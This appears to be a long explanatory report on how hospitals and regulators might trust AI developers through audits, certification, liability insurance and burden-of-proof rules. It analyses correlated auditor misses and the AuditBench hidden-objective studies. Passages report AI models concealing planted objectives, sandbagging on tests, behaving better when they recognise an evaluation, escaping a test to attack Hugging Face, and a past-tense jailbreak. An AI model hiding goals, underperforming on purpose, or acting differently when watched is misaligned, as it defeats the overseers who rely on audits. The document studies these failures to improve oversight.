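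The faster something can change, the more often auditors would check it. They might examine governance, security and safety culture once or twice a year. They would also review each training run, release and serious incident, while software would continuously monitor the model's behaviour and settings. Continuous monitoring matters because small risks add up. If each weekly update has a 2% chance of breaking one of a certification's conditions, the chance that all of them still hold after a year is 0.98 to the power of 52, or about 35%.

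Under this scheme, the release of the fifth model would prompt a review. The hospital could carry over recent findings about the company's security and release procedure, but not findings about how the fourth model behaved. It would need to trust the developer mainly until the new review was finished. That limited trust is much easier to justify than a belief that everything the developer makes is safe.

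The scheme depends on agreement about which changes matter, and so far there is none. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be before it counts, but AI auditors have no accepted equivalent for a new filter or a modest gain in ability. Buyers would soon ignore a certification that was suspended after every small change, while one that was almost never suspended would stay in force after the evidence for it was out of date.

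### Licensed certifiers

Someone also has to decide what counts as passing. Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors work under a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. The body would set standards for auditors, with final approval from government, and could take away their accreditation. Other proposals would also let private certifiers write many of the safety rules.

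Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in 2023. Government would license several private regulators and hold them accountable for safety. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of them, but could choose which one and switch. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains the reasoning behind such proposals before criticising them. Legislators and agencies understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and fixed rules can't keep up with the technology. Private verifiers work closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to keep their standards current.

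Ball's version is voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and can show they are independent of the industry. Each body would publish its own technical standards, certify the developers that met them and audit those developers once a year. The commission would check whether the bodies were competent and diligent, but would have no broad power to write rules.

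Ball's proposal would protect a certified developer from tort lawsuits over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The developer would still be liable for harm from its own use of a model, for example if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers. The protection would probably not cover a patient's claim that the hospital's model put the wrong dose in a discharge letter if a doctor had requested the letter in good faith, because nobody had misused the model.

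The laboratory markets gave a reason to be wary of trading liability for audits, since liability was the protection that worked. Ball replies that liability for misuse would work badly in AI anyway. Almost any human act draws on intelligence, so a court could call almost any misuse of an intelligent machine foreseeable. Lawyers would also have a reason to sue whichever company had the most money, even if another was more to blame. He compares AI to the telephone network, whose owner does not have to compensate victims of phone fraud. But an AI model might make a fraudster better at fraud, which a telephone network does not do. Brundage and colleagues are more guarded. They think the case for a liability shield is strongest for deliberate misuse that a developer could not have prevented even with best practices. They also think a broad shield in return for shallow audits would make things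 worse.

Ball proposes an unusual safeguard in case developers all choose the most lenient certifier. If the commission revoked a certifier's licence for negligence, every developer certified by that body would lose its legal protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax. Ball admits that this is "a blunt instrument", and a commission might hesitate to use it against a body that had certified most of the industry.

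Fathom, a nonprofit, turned Ball's plan into model legislation that calls the certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs). Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published the plan, and he and a Fathom colleague also helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. The two proposals therefore shouldn't count as separate expert endorsements of auditing.

### When the developer writes the standard

An auditor can also hold a developer to its own rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether the company did what it promised in its framework, such as completing the required tests before a release.

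Passing an audit is good evidence of habits that carry over to the next model, because it shows that the company kept its word under pressure from competitors and a launch date. But it doesn't show whether the promises were strong enough. One developer might promise to withhold any model that fails a test for help with biological weapons, while another promises only to consider the test result. Both could pass their audits, and the hospital would see the same result for each.

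The frameworks also have gaps. Brundage and colleagues compared the safety policies of several large developers and found that they fully covered only information security, and partly covered misuse, unintended behaviour and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. The law does not fill all of these gaps, because many places require a company to have a safety policy but specify little about what it must contain. A buyer who reads a compliance review therefore needs to read the framework as well.

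Licensed certifiers would avoid some of this by applying one standard to several developers. The hospital could compare two companies certified by the same body, although it would still need to know how demanding that body was.

### Laws and bills at the end of 2026

Sources disagree about whether the best-known of these bills, California's SB 813, became law. The Institute for Law and AI reports that it failed. But the legislative record reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the Secretary of State entered it into law on 9 September 2026 as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. The journalist Richard Ramos also reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed it, along with AB 1405, a bill on the auditors.

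The confusion may come from how much the bill changed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. Another early version would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. The official digest of the enacted law mentions neither benefit. Fathom sponsored the bill, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. It got a state system for choosing certifiers but not the legal reward central to Ball's plan.

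| Law or bill | What it covers | What a pass earns | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | The risk management of the largest frontier developers, audited by licensed IVOs | Compliance with the act's audit requirement | Introduced in the House in July 2026; still before Congress in September |
| Connecticut's pilot | Certification by up to five state-approved IVOs | Some help in court, but not a full shield | Enacted in spring 2026 |
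| California SB 813 | Assessment of AI systems and models by state-designated IVOs | No legal protection mentioned in the official digest | Became law on 9 September 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | A state registry of AI auditors | Nothing for developers | Became law on 9 September 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to providing a legal basis for trusting a developer as a whole. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes it as requiring audits of models, but the auditor would mainly decide whether the company's safety protocols were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The same protocols would presumably govern the company's next model. OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill.

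The act would also bind developers that don't want an audit, at least among the largest. Under a voluntary system, a careless company can stay out, and Brundage and colleagues worry that responsible developers would bear costs that their rivals avoid. The hospital could still favour certified developers, but that would not protect anyone from a company that had never applied.

California's new law would help the hospital less with an unexamined model. Its digest defines IVOs by their expertise in assessing the risks of "an AI system or model", so a favourable assessment may cover only the system the IVO examined. The digest describes a yearly report from each IVO to the state, whereas Ball wanted a yearly audit of each developer. California's Government Operations Agency also has until 1 January 2028 to set up the process for selecting and regulating IVOs, and the developer will probably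 have replaced the fifth model by then.

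## The case against relying on audits of the developer

Critics object to these plans for different reasons. Some expect competition to make auditors lenient. Others doubt that even an honest auditor can test a model well enough to certify it. A third group objects to any system in which a developer may release a model unless somebody finds a fault. If the first group prevailed, the hospital would have an insurer's price to rely on. If the second did, it would have a set of much narrower claims, and if the third did, a government's approval of the fifth model.

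### Competition among certifiers

Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that a market of licensed certifiers will put speed and cost ahead of safety. Scholl, an independent policy analyst, relies on three premises:

1. Developers choose and pay their certifier, and they want as little oversight as possible, much as builders want lenient fire codes.
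2. A certifier that turns a developer away loses income at once, while any penalty for leniency comes late and is small. His main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.
3. Buyers won't put this right. Someone buying a house wants a strict fire code because she doesn't want it to burn down. Some buyers of AI may prefer a developer with an undemanding certifier, because they would bear only part of the harm.

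If all three hold, certifiers will apply the least demanding rules the government allows and compete on how quickly and cheaply they do it.

Even supporters of auditing accept much of the first premise. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind both of the state's new auditor laws, points out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The second premise is easier to dispute. A government could revoke a lenient certifier's licence, and under Ball's plan the certifier's clients would suffer too. Scholl replies that governments have deliberately spared large accounting firms because they feared leaving too few. A state with only five certifiers, the most that Connecticut's pilot allows, might hesitate to revoke a licence for the same reason.

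The government could instead assign certifiers at random, so that they couldn't win clients by being lenient. Scholl objects that this would also remove the competition that is supposed to make certifiers improve their methods. That is a serious drawback for people who want the market to advance the science of testing, but a hospital that mainly wants an honest answer might accept it. Scholl doesn't propose a replacement, and his objection is more to the way developers would hire auditors than to auditing itself.

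### An insurer in place of the certifier

The law professor Gabriel Weil, who wrote the Institute for Law and AI essay, makes a similar diagnosis and does propose a replacement, which is to require AI developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but would not need to judge which models are safe. The insurer would assess the developer, set a premium and pay for the harm if its assessment was too optimistic. It could also make cover conditional on the developer fixing particular problems.

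An insurer that covers the harm from accidents has a stronger incentive than a certifier to judge the risk accurately. Suppose a developer's practices carry a 2% chance each year of an accident that costs other people $500 million, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. A certifier earns $2 million a year from the developer and would pay a $20 million fine if the accident happened after it had approved the company. On average, approval costs the certifier $400,000 a year in fines, while refusal costs it $2 million in fees, so it approves. An insurer that covers the full $500 million loses money on average unless it charges at least $10 million a year, but if it charges far more, a rival can take the client. The developer can lower its premium by becoming safer.

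*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also argues that firms selling AI assurance have too little money at stake in the risks they assess. Its contributors include Weil and insurers, who would sell the cover, so the report is not independent support for his view.

Weil's plan would still use audits. The insurer could hire the same specialists a certifier would, or an independent evaluation firm, and they would answer to a client that loses money when the evaluation is wrong. Each policy would cover all of the developer's operations for a year. A new frontier training run or capabilities beyond those already evaluated would trigger a new assessment, but ordinary updates would not. The insurer would therefore be risking its own money on its trust in the developer as a whole. Because the developer would get no legal immunity, the plan would also preserve liability,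 the protection that worked best in the laboratory markets.

Insurers have money at stake, but this has not yet made them well informed. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their clients run or whether the safeguards the clients describe exist. Trout and colleagues report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents sits in older policies that don't mention the risk or price it in. In one survey they cite, nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. In another, only a fifth of businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but they suggest that some underwriters overestimate how well their clients manage AI risk.

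Past losses will help insurers set prices less than they do in car insurance, because AI agents change too quickly. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers also use model evaluation results when setting prices. Weil adds that an insurer doesn't need an exact probability, only a price at which it is willing to provide cover, and that it can charge more where the evidence is thin. Insurers covered satellite launches before there was any record of satellite losses. Charging more for uncertainty would also give developers a reason to let outsiders see more. But if the evaluations are poor, the insurer will be guessing too, even though it has a strong incentive to guess carefully.

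### Losses larger than an insurer can pay

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) draws on a 1982 list of conditions that make a risk insurable, including that insurers can assess how likely and how severe a loss would be, and that the largest possible loss has a limit. Wrong doses in discharge letters could meet both conditions once insurers had enough data, but a pandemic that someone started with a model's help would probably meet neither.

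According to Trout and colleagues, catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not exceed their capacity. They consider larger losses almost uninsurable. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, 800 times a $20 billion pool of capital.

Losses larger than the insurer can pay also make the premium too low. Suppose the developer in the earlier example also runs a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But an insurer with $20 billion can't lose more than that, so it needs to add only $20 million a year to the premium to cover this risk. The developer would pay for 2% of the expected harm. Weil concedes that for such risks the insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor.

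He and others suggest several additions. All frontier developers could owe a share of the damages if any one of them caused a catastrophe, as nuclear operators do in the United States. The government could pay for losses above a limit, as it does for terrorism. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a separate company, collect regular payments from the developer, and lose their money if a defined catastrophe occurred. Compensation would not depend on an insurer's ability to pay, because the money would already be set aside, but victims could get no more than investors had put in.

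These measures would compensate more people, but they wouldn't all make developers more careful. If taxpayers cover the largest losses, neither the developer nor its insurer has to pay for them. Shared liability encourages more care because it gives each company a reason to watch its rivals. Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses, which would make a developer pay for a dangerous practice while it still has the money.

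His most useful reply is that the same precautions often prevent both small and large harms. His example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Weakened safeguards and failed containment could also lead to something far worse. The overlap is plausible for security and containment, but less so for a model that behaves well until it is capable enough to do serious damage, because the insurer would have no small claims to learn from.

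More immediately, the hospital might buy a policy and find that it did not cover a defect in the fifth model. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses from failures at the company supplying the model. Requiring the developer to carry insurance would help, since the hospital or its patients could then claim against the developer, up to the developer's policy limit.

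### Tests too weak for a certificate

Even an auditor with no conflict of interest and all the time it asks for may be unable to certify how a model will behave. A certificate is a prediction about situations that nobody tested, so it is reliable only if the tests resemble those situations or the model behaves the same way in them as it did in the tests. Many researchers doubt that auditors can currently establish either condition.

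*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) explains that safety is especially hard to predict from a sample because a few strong deviations can change the overall verdict. An assistant that follows instructions 9,999 times and sabotages the ten-thousandth task is unsafe despite its 99.99% success rate. Tests that show good average behaviour are weak evidence against such exceptions unless they cover a very large variety of situations.

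Such exceptions have been observed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which people got past a model's safeguards by putting a harmful request in the past tense. It also cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions. Models that had done well on standard tests still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers, which a hospital relying on the test scores would not have expected.

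Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that evaluators are losing the ability to examine models that believe nobody is watching. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said that results become less accurate as evaluators move from testing single models to testing groups of agents working together.

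More testing doesn't necessarily help. A clean result is reassuring only to the extent that a safe model is more likely to produce it than a dangerous one. If a dangerous model recognises the test and behaves well, it will produce clean results every time, just as a safe model would. A thousand clean results should then leave the hospital as worried as it was before the first. But a thousand look much more impressive than one, so many weak tests can create unfounded confidence.

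Even tests that work may be needed in very large numbers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many it takes to shift belief towards safety by a factor of two, with answers ranging from 138 to 138,629. The paper also distinguishes refusing particular wordings from avoiding the underlying harm, so testing many similar prompts may show only that the model refuses those prompts.

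The same paper gives a reason not to dismiss testing altogether. For a kind of harm with a base rate of 1%, it finds that a laboratory running AdvBench, an existing set of harmful requests, could justify a tenfold shift towards safety, which is a stronger claim than current system cards make. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who warned about the limits of test results, also told NPR there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal. Conrad Stosz of Transluce considers evaluation results among the best safety evidence the industry has.

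This objection is much weaker against audits of the developer's own conduct, which auditors can check from records. But confirming that the developer ran a test is of little use if the test is poor.

Someone who accepts this objection would replace a general certificate with narrower statements, such as how a model responded to known attacks and how much worse it did against new ones. They would also observe the model in use. The hospital, for example, could start with one ward and have doctors check every letter and record the errors. This would work well for common mistakes, but not for catastrophes or very rare failures.

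### Making the developer prove its case

Audits will often be inconclusive because the evaluators find no dangerous capability but can't rule one out. The developer can then release the model under a rule that allows release unless someone shows that the model is dangerous, but not under a rule that requires the developer to show that it is safe.

The blog post *Shifting the burden of proof* argues for the second rule on three grounds. A catastrophe would be far worse than a delay in AI's benefits. Tests may miss dangers, particularly if a model has a reason to hide them. And developers have more money, expertise and access than independent auditors, so they are better placed to produce the evidence. The post concludes that developers should have to make the case for safety to a government or government-approved body, as drug companies do.

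The first of these grounds depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *B* the benefit of releasing it now if it is safe, and *L* the loss if it is dangerous. Release is worthwhile on average only if

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

*p* has to be below about 9% if the loss would be ten times the benefit, and below about 0.1% if it would be a thousand times the benefit. A few weeks of inconclusive tests are unlikely to establish that *p* is as low as 0.1%. So the argument is much stronger for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon than for a small change to a letter-writing tool.

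Reversing the burden would also give evaluators more bargaining power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms to evaluators. At present, a developer can give evaluators four days and still release its model on schedule. If it needed approval, an unfinished review would delay the release, so the developer would have a reason to give reviewers the time and records they wanted.

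Versions of this idea have gained support. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, as saying that having to convince a regulator, as drug companies must, "seems like the very least we should have for AI". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, proposed in December 2026, would require independent safety tests before anyone used or deployed the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous of them.

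Anthropic's draft AI bill would leave a model on the market after an inconclusive audit. Developers would have to test their models and allow regular independent reviews, but the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring about 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The threat would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control. Only the Commerce Department could bring a case, and only federal judges in Washington could halt the model, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

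The drug-style rule has a serious problem of its own, since it could amount to a ban. *Shifting the burden of proof* admits that researchers don't yet have concrete answers about what evidence would show a model to be safe. If the critics of evaluation science are right, no developer could meet a demanding standard. Some supporters would welcome a ban on the most dangerous systems, but it would be hard to justify one for every model a hospital might use. The authority would also need an agreed threshold for which updates require a new review, and AI auditors still lack one.

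The authority might also face pressure. Scholl doubts that certifiers could insulate facts from politics, and points out that vaccines are still politically disputed despite the evidence for them. A public body could have the same problem. In a country whose president has called proposals to regulate AI a hoax, officials might approve models without examining them closely.

### Which tests a public body should run

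A government could run the tests that most need independence and leave the rest to private auditors. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 study by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, examines nine auditing systems in industries such as aviation, finance and nuclear energy, and sets out a way to divide the tasks between the two.

They first ask how critical an audit is, which depends on how large and uncertain the risks are, how costly the claims are to check, and how sensitive the necessary information is. They then choose an auditor with the staff and access to do the work efficiently. They would use an auditor chosen by the company only where people understand the risks well and have standardised the tests. Neither is yet true of the most dangerous capabilities of frontier AI.

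On this reasoning, public bodies should take part directly in safety-critical tests that look inside a model or use special access to it. Private firms could run simpler tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs, and could audit the company's governance and security under public oversight. Private auditors would then still do much of the work that might justify developer-level trust, so the proposal conflicts with the favourable case less than it first appears to.

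The evidence for this division is suggestive. In the nine cases, governments were more involved where the audits were more critical and a few companies dominated the industry. But Stein and colleagues did not measure whether the systems with more government involvement worked better, and they say their study doesn't establish cause and effect. They estimate that a public body would need hundreds of staff for the task. Weil thinks a government able to supervise certifiers well would have little reason to outsource the work to them.

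Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would have government officials test models, inspect each developer's practices and judge whether its safety framework was adequate. Accredited private verifiers might later assist, but only the government could impose binding consequences. The hospital would no longer have to wonder whether the developer had passed an audit against promises that were too weak.

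### Four factual questions

Some of the disagreement is about how much risk people should accept. Much of the rest depends on four questions of fact:

- Do several audits justify much more confidence than one? They do if later auditors catch what earlier ones missed, but not if all of them rely on the same weak tests or incomplete records.
- Does a finding about one model hold for the next? The favourable case needs the company's habits and safeguards to carry over, and needs them to affect how safe the new model is. If they don't, each release needs its own examination.
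- Do auditors report accurately when the developer chooses them, pays them or controls their access? If not, someone else has to appoint them, or they need to bear some of the losses when they are wrong.
- How much would enough auditing cost, in money, skilled staff and delay? If examining every important release is affordable, the hospital has little need for developer-level trust. If it isn't, somebody has to decide which claims to check and how often.

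## Whether several audits add up to more than one

Suppose three auditors examine the claim that a developer's fourth model does not work covertly against its instructions, and all three pass it. The hospital will feel surer than it would after one pass. How much surer it should be depends on the miss rate, which is the probability that an auditor passes a false claim, and on whether the three auditors tend to miss the same false claims.

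### How confidence grows with each pass

Suppose that of 1,000 claims of this kind, 700 are true and 300 are false. Before any audit, the hospital should be 70% confident in a claim picked at random. Suppose also that auditors pass every true claim and 40% of false ones. The first auditor then passes all 700 true claims and 120 of the false ones. Of the 820 claims that passed, 85.4% are true.

If the second auditor's misses are unrelated to the first's, she passes 40% of the remaining 120 false claims, or 48. A third auditor passes about 19 of those. The hospital's confidence rises to 93.6% after two passes and 97.3% after three. In general, Bayes' rule gives

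confidence = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *M*),

where *p* is the confidence before any audit and *M* is the probability that a false claim passes every audit. With independent misses, *M* is 0.4 after one audit, 0.4² = 0.16 after two and 0.4³ = 0.064 after three.

Now suppose the auditors share a blind spot. Perhaps the developer withheld the same record from all of them, or they all used a test that the model could recognise, so every auditor passes the same 60 of the 300 false claims. These common-cause misses account for 20 points of the 40% miss rate. The first auditor also misses a quarter of the other 240 false claims, or 60, through her own errors. The second auditor misses a quarter of those 60, or 15, and the third misses about 4 of the 15. After *n* audits, *M* is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25ⁿ.

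| Passes | False claims left if misses are independent | Confidence | False claims left if half the miss rate is common-cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 85.4% | 120 | 85.4% |
| 2 | 48 | 93.6% | 75 | 90.3% |
| 3 | 19 | 97.3% | 64 | 91.7% |
| No limit | Close to 0 | Close to 100% | 60 | 92.1% |

The two cases look identical after one audit, so even an auditor who knew her exact miss rate could not tell the hospital how much a second audit would add. With the shared blind spot, the third pass adds little more than one point, and a hundred more passes together would add less than half a point.

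An auditor who works differently can add more confidence than a better one who works the same way. After three auditors with the shared blind spot have passed a claim, a pass from a fourth auditor of the same kind would raise confidence from 91.7% to 92.0%. A fourth auditor who misses 50% of false claims, but independently of the others, would catch half of the 60 false claims that the others could not catch, and a pass from her would raise confidence to 95.6%.

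The 40% and the 20 points are only illustrations. To measure them for real audits, someone would need a large set of claims already known to be false. Software engineers have run a roughly similar experiment on programs.

### Separately written programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several people write the same program without consulting each other. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Airbus used a two-version form to control the slats and flaps of its A310. The expected gain in reliability depends on the assumption that separately written versions fail independently, as does the 97.3% above.

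In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each version first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 versions on a million new cases and compared their answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

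Six of the students' programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the cases, including two cases on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on only about 126 cases.

Copying is an unlikely explanation, since the shared faults turned up at both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not at the limited precision the computer used. More than one programmer forgot to check for one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson say the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment, did not cause the faults either. Even the version by the most experienced real-time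 programmer shared several faults with others.

About half of the faults involved two or more versions. One possible reason is that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody. The students largely agreed on which parts had given them the most trouble. Another possible reason is that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If this also happens in AI, a developer's own staff will already have fixed the problems that a competent reader easily notices, and an outside auditor will mostly face the ones that competent readers overlook.

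Writing the versions separately still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that exactly one version failed on about 15,200 cases, so when any version failed, the other 26 were usually right. The experiment also used a single short program, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that their result would hold for others. Supporters of the method attacked the study anyway, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. The result does rule out treating independence as the default, so an auditor who multiplies miss rates needs a reason to think the misses are independent.

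For the worst failures, it may be impossible to show from data that audits fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail, because two versions fail together too rarely for researchers to measure how often it happens. Auditors who certify that a model won't help cause a pandemic would face the same problem, since there will never be a thousand such claims known to be false with which to measure how often auditors make the same mistake.

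### Two kinds of evidence for one claim

A second auditor could look at a different kind of evidence instead of repeating the same check. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) calculated how much this adds to confidence in a claim that a safety system fails less than once in every thousand times it is needed. One line of evidence is a long series of tests without a failure. It depends on the testers having a correct way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, which engineers call an oracle. The other is a formal check that the program matches its specification, which is weak evidence if the specification is wrong.

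In the most encouraging example, either line of evidence alone leaves 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together leave 4.5%. That is a large improvement, but it is about three times the 1.4% that multiplying the two doubts would give. In another example, testing alone leaves 7.4% doubt and the formal check alone leaves 12%. Together they leave 6.2%, so adding the formal check to testing hardly helps.

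One reason for the difference is how often both assumptions are wrong at once. If the specification is wrong, the chance that the oracle is wrong too is 29% in the first example and 50% in the second. In a more extreme comparison, an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that the specification is wrong, and then sees the system pass the formal check and 4,602 tests. Given this same evidence, the remaining doubt is 0.02% if the oracle is sound whenever the specification is wrong, and 9.8% if the oracle is always unsound in those cases.

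Littlewood and Wright worked from assumed beliefs and did not study real systems, so their percentages don't carry over to AI, but the structure of their argument does. One auditor might test a model for covert behaviour while another reads the company's training records, yet both may be relying on the developer's word that this is the model customers will use. If it isn't, they are both wrong. Checking that one fact could help the hospital more than hiring a third auditor.

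More strangely, the calculations also show that a perfect test record can make an expert less confident. She begins 99.6% sure of the claim, but after the system passes 17,921 tests without a failure, her confidence falls to 66.8%. She had expected a good but imperfect system, with about seven failures in that many tests. Seeing none makes her suspect that the oracle cannot detect failures. Her estimate of the chance that it is faulty rises from under 1% to 47%, and a faulty oracle also makes it more likely that the specification, and therefore the system, is bad.

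Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts would ever hold beliefs like these. But a hospital could reasonably react the same way to a model that passes every auditor's tests. If the developer's own staff report occasional lapses and outsiders never see one, the outsiders' tests may not be working.

### Searching models for planted objectives

Researchers can measure how often AI audits miss faults by planting one themselves. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

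This was encouraging because the model had been trained to hide what the teams were looking for. It also shows why a second team is worth having, since a developer that had hired only the fourth team would have received a clean report. But researchers can't tell from a single planted objective whether different teams tend to miss the same things. They need many hidden behaviours for that, and people who have been told the answer can't repeat the test. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes AI investigators that can repeat the search any number of times.

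Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI investigator look for planted behaviours in 56 versions of one open model. Each version had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator could always chat with the model, and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run, it could guess the behaviour up to ten times, and it succeeded if any guess was right. It tried each combination of model and tool 16 times.

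With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. When it could also read conversations collected by Petri, an automated testing program, it succeeded in 30.9%. A developer choosing between the two might see little difference. But they found different things:

| Planted behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with Petri's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information when users might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
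| Agrees with users even when they are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |

These counts give a rough estimate of what a second audit adds. If a model is equally likely to have either behaviour, an investigator with chat alone misses it 40% of the time. Two such investigators would both miss it 27% of the time, rather than the 16% expected if their misses were independent, because nearly all their misses are on the same behaviour. Replacing one of them with an investigator using Petri would lower the figure to 15%. Two investigators with Petri would do about as well, since Petri's misses are spread more evenly over the two behaviours. The researchers picked out these behaviours because the contrast was large, so the gain from mixing methods will often be smaller.

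Whole groups of methods can miss the same behaviour. The investigator rarely noticed the model's favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers by chatting with it, and none of the tools that look inside the model helped. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the investigator found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew where to look. Five clean reports from auditors who lacked this tool would have given a hospital little reason for confidence.

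The investigator's success also depended on how researchers had trained the model. Across all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Using different methods helps only if at least one works on the model being audited, and an auditor of a real model doesn't know which group the model resembles.

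Sheshadri and colleagues also found that investigators who read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those who could only chat with it. In half of those runs, the investigator used the questions to follow up Petri's ideas and missed behaviours that an investigator with chat alone would normally have found. Similarly, human auditors who start by reading an earlier auditor's report may save time but miss what the first auditor missed. It would be better for each auditor to investigate first and compare findings afterwards.

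Limited access can also cause several audits to miss the same problem. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another exercise, in which investigators looked for models that were deliberately underperforming on tests. Those who could only send prompts and read the answers could not identify them. Adding more investigators with the same access would probably not have helped much.

These experiments tested an AI investigator, not an experienced audit team, and the model it examined is much weaker than frontier models. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of what METR or Apollo would find in a frontier model. The pattern of misses is more informative, because it shows that repeating one method leaves a lot undiscovered and that a different method can find some of it.

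### Models that recognise tests

Several audits can all miss a problem for the same reason. In AI, the most worrying case is a model that behaves better when it recognises a test, because it can mislead every auditor who relies on such tests.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model read 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and answered several questions about where each one came from. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best, so the problem may be getting worse.

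These scores show what models can do when asked whether they are being tested, but not how often they consider the question unprompted. To estimate that, researchers usually count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9% of the records from one of Anthropic's tests. Li and colleagues report that the figure for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose from 20% to 80% during training. They treat such counts as a minimum because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

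Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one study in which adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. In another study, the same kind of change had at most small effects on the answers of several open models. Both results may be right, because the studies measured different things. A model could answer a factual question the same way in a test as in real use but be more careful about breaking rules when it suspects someone is watching.

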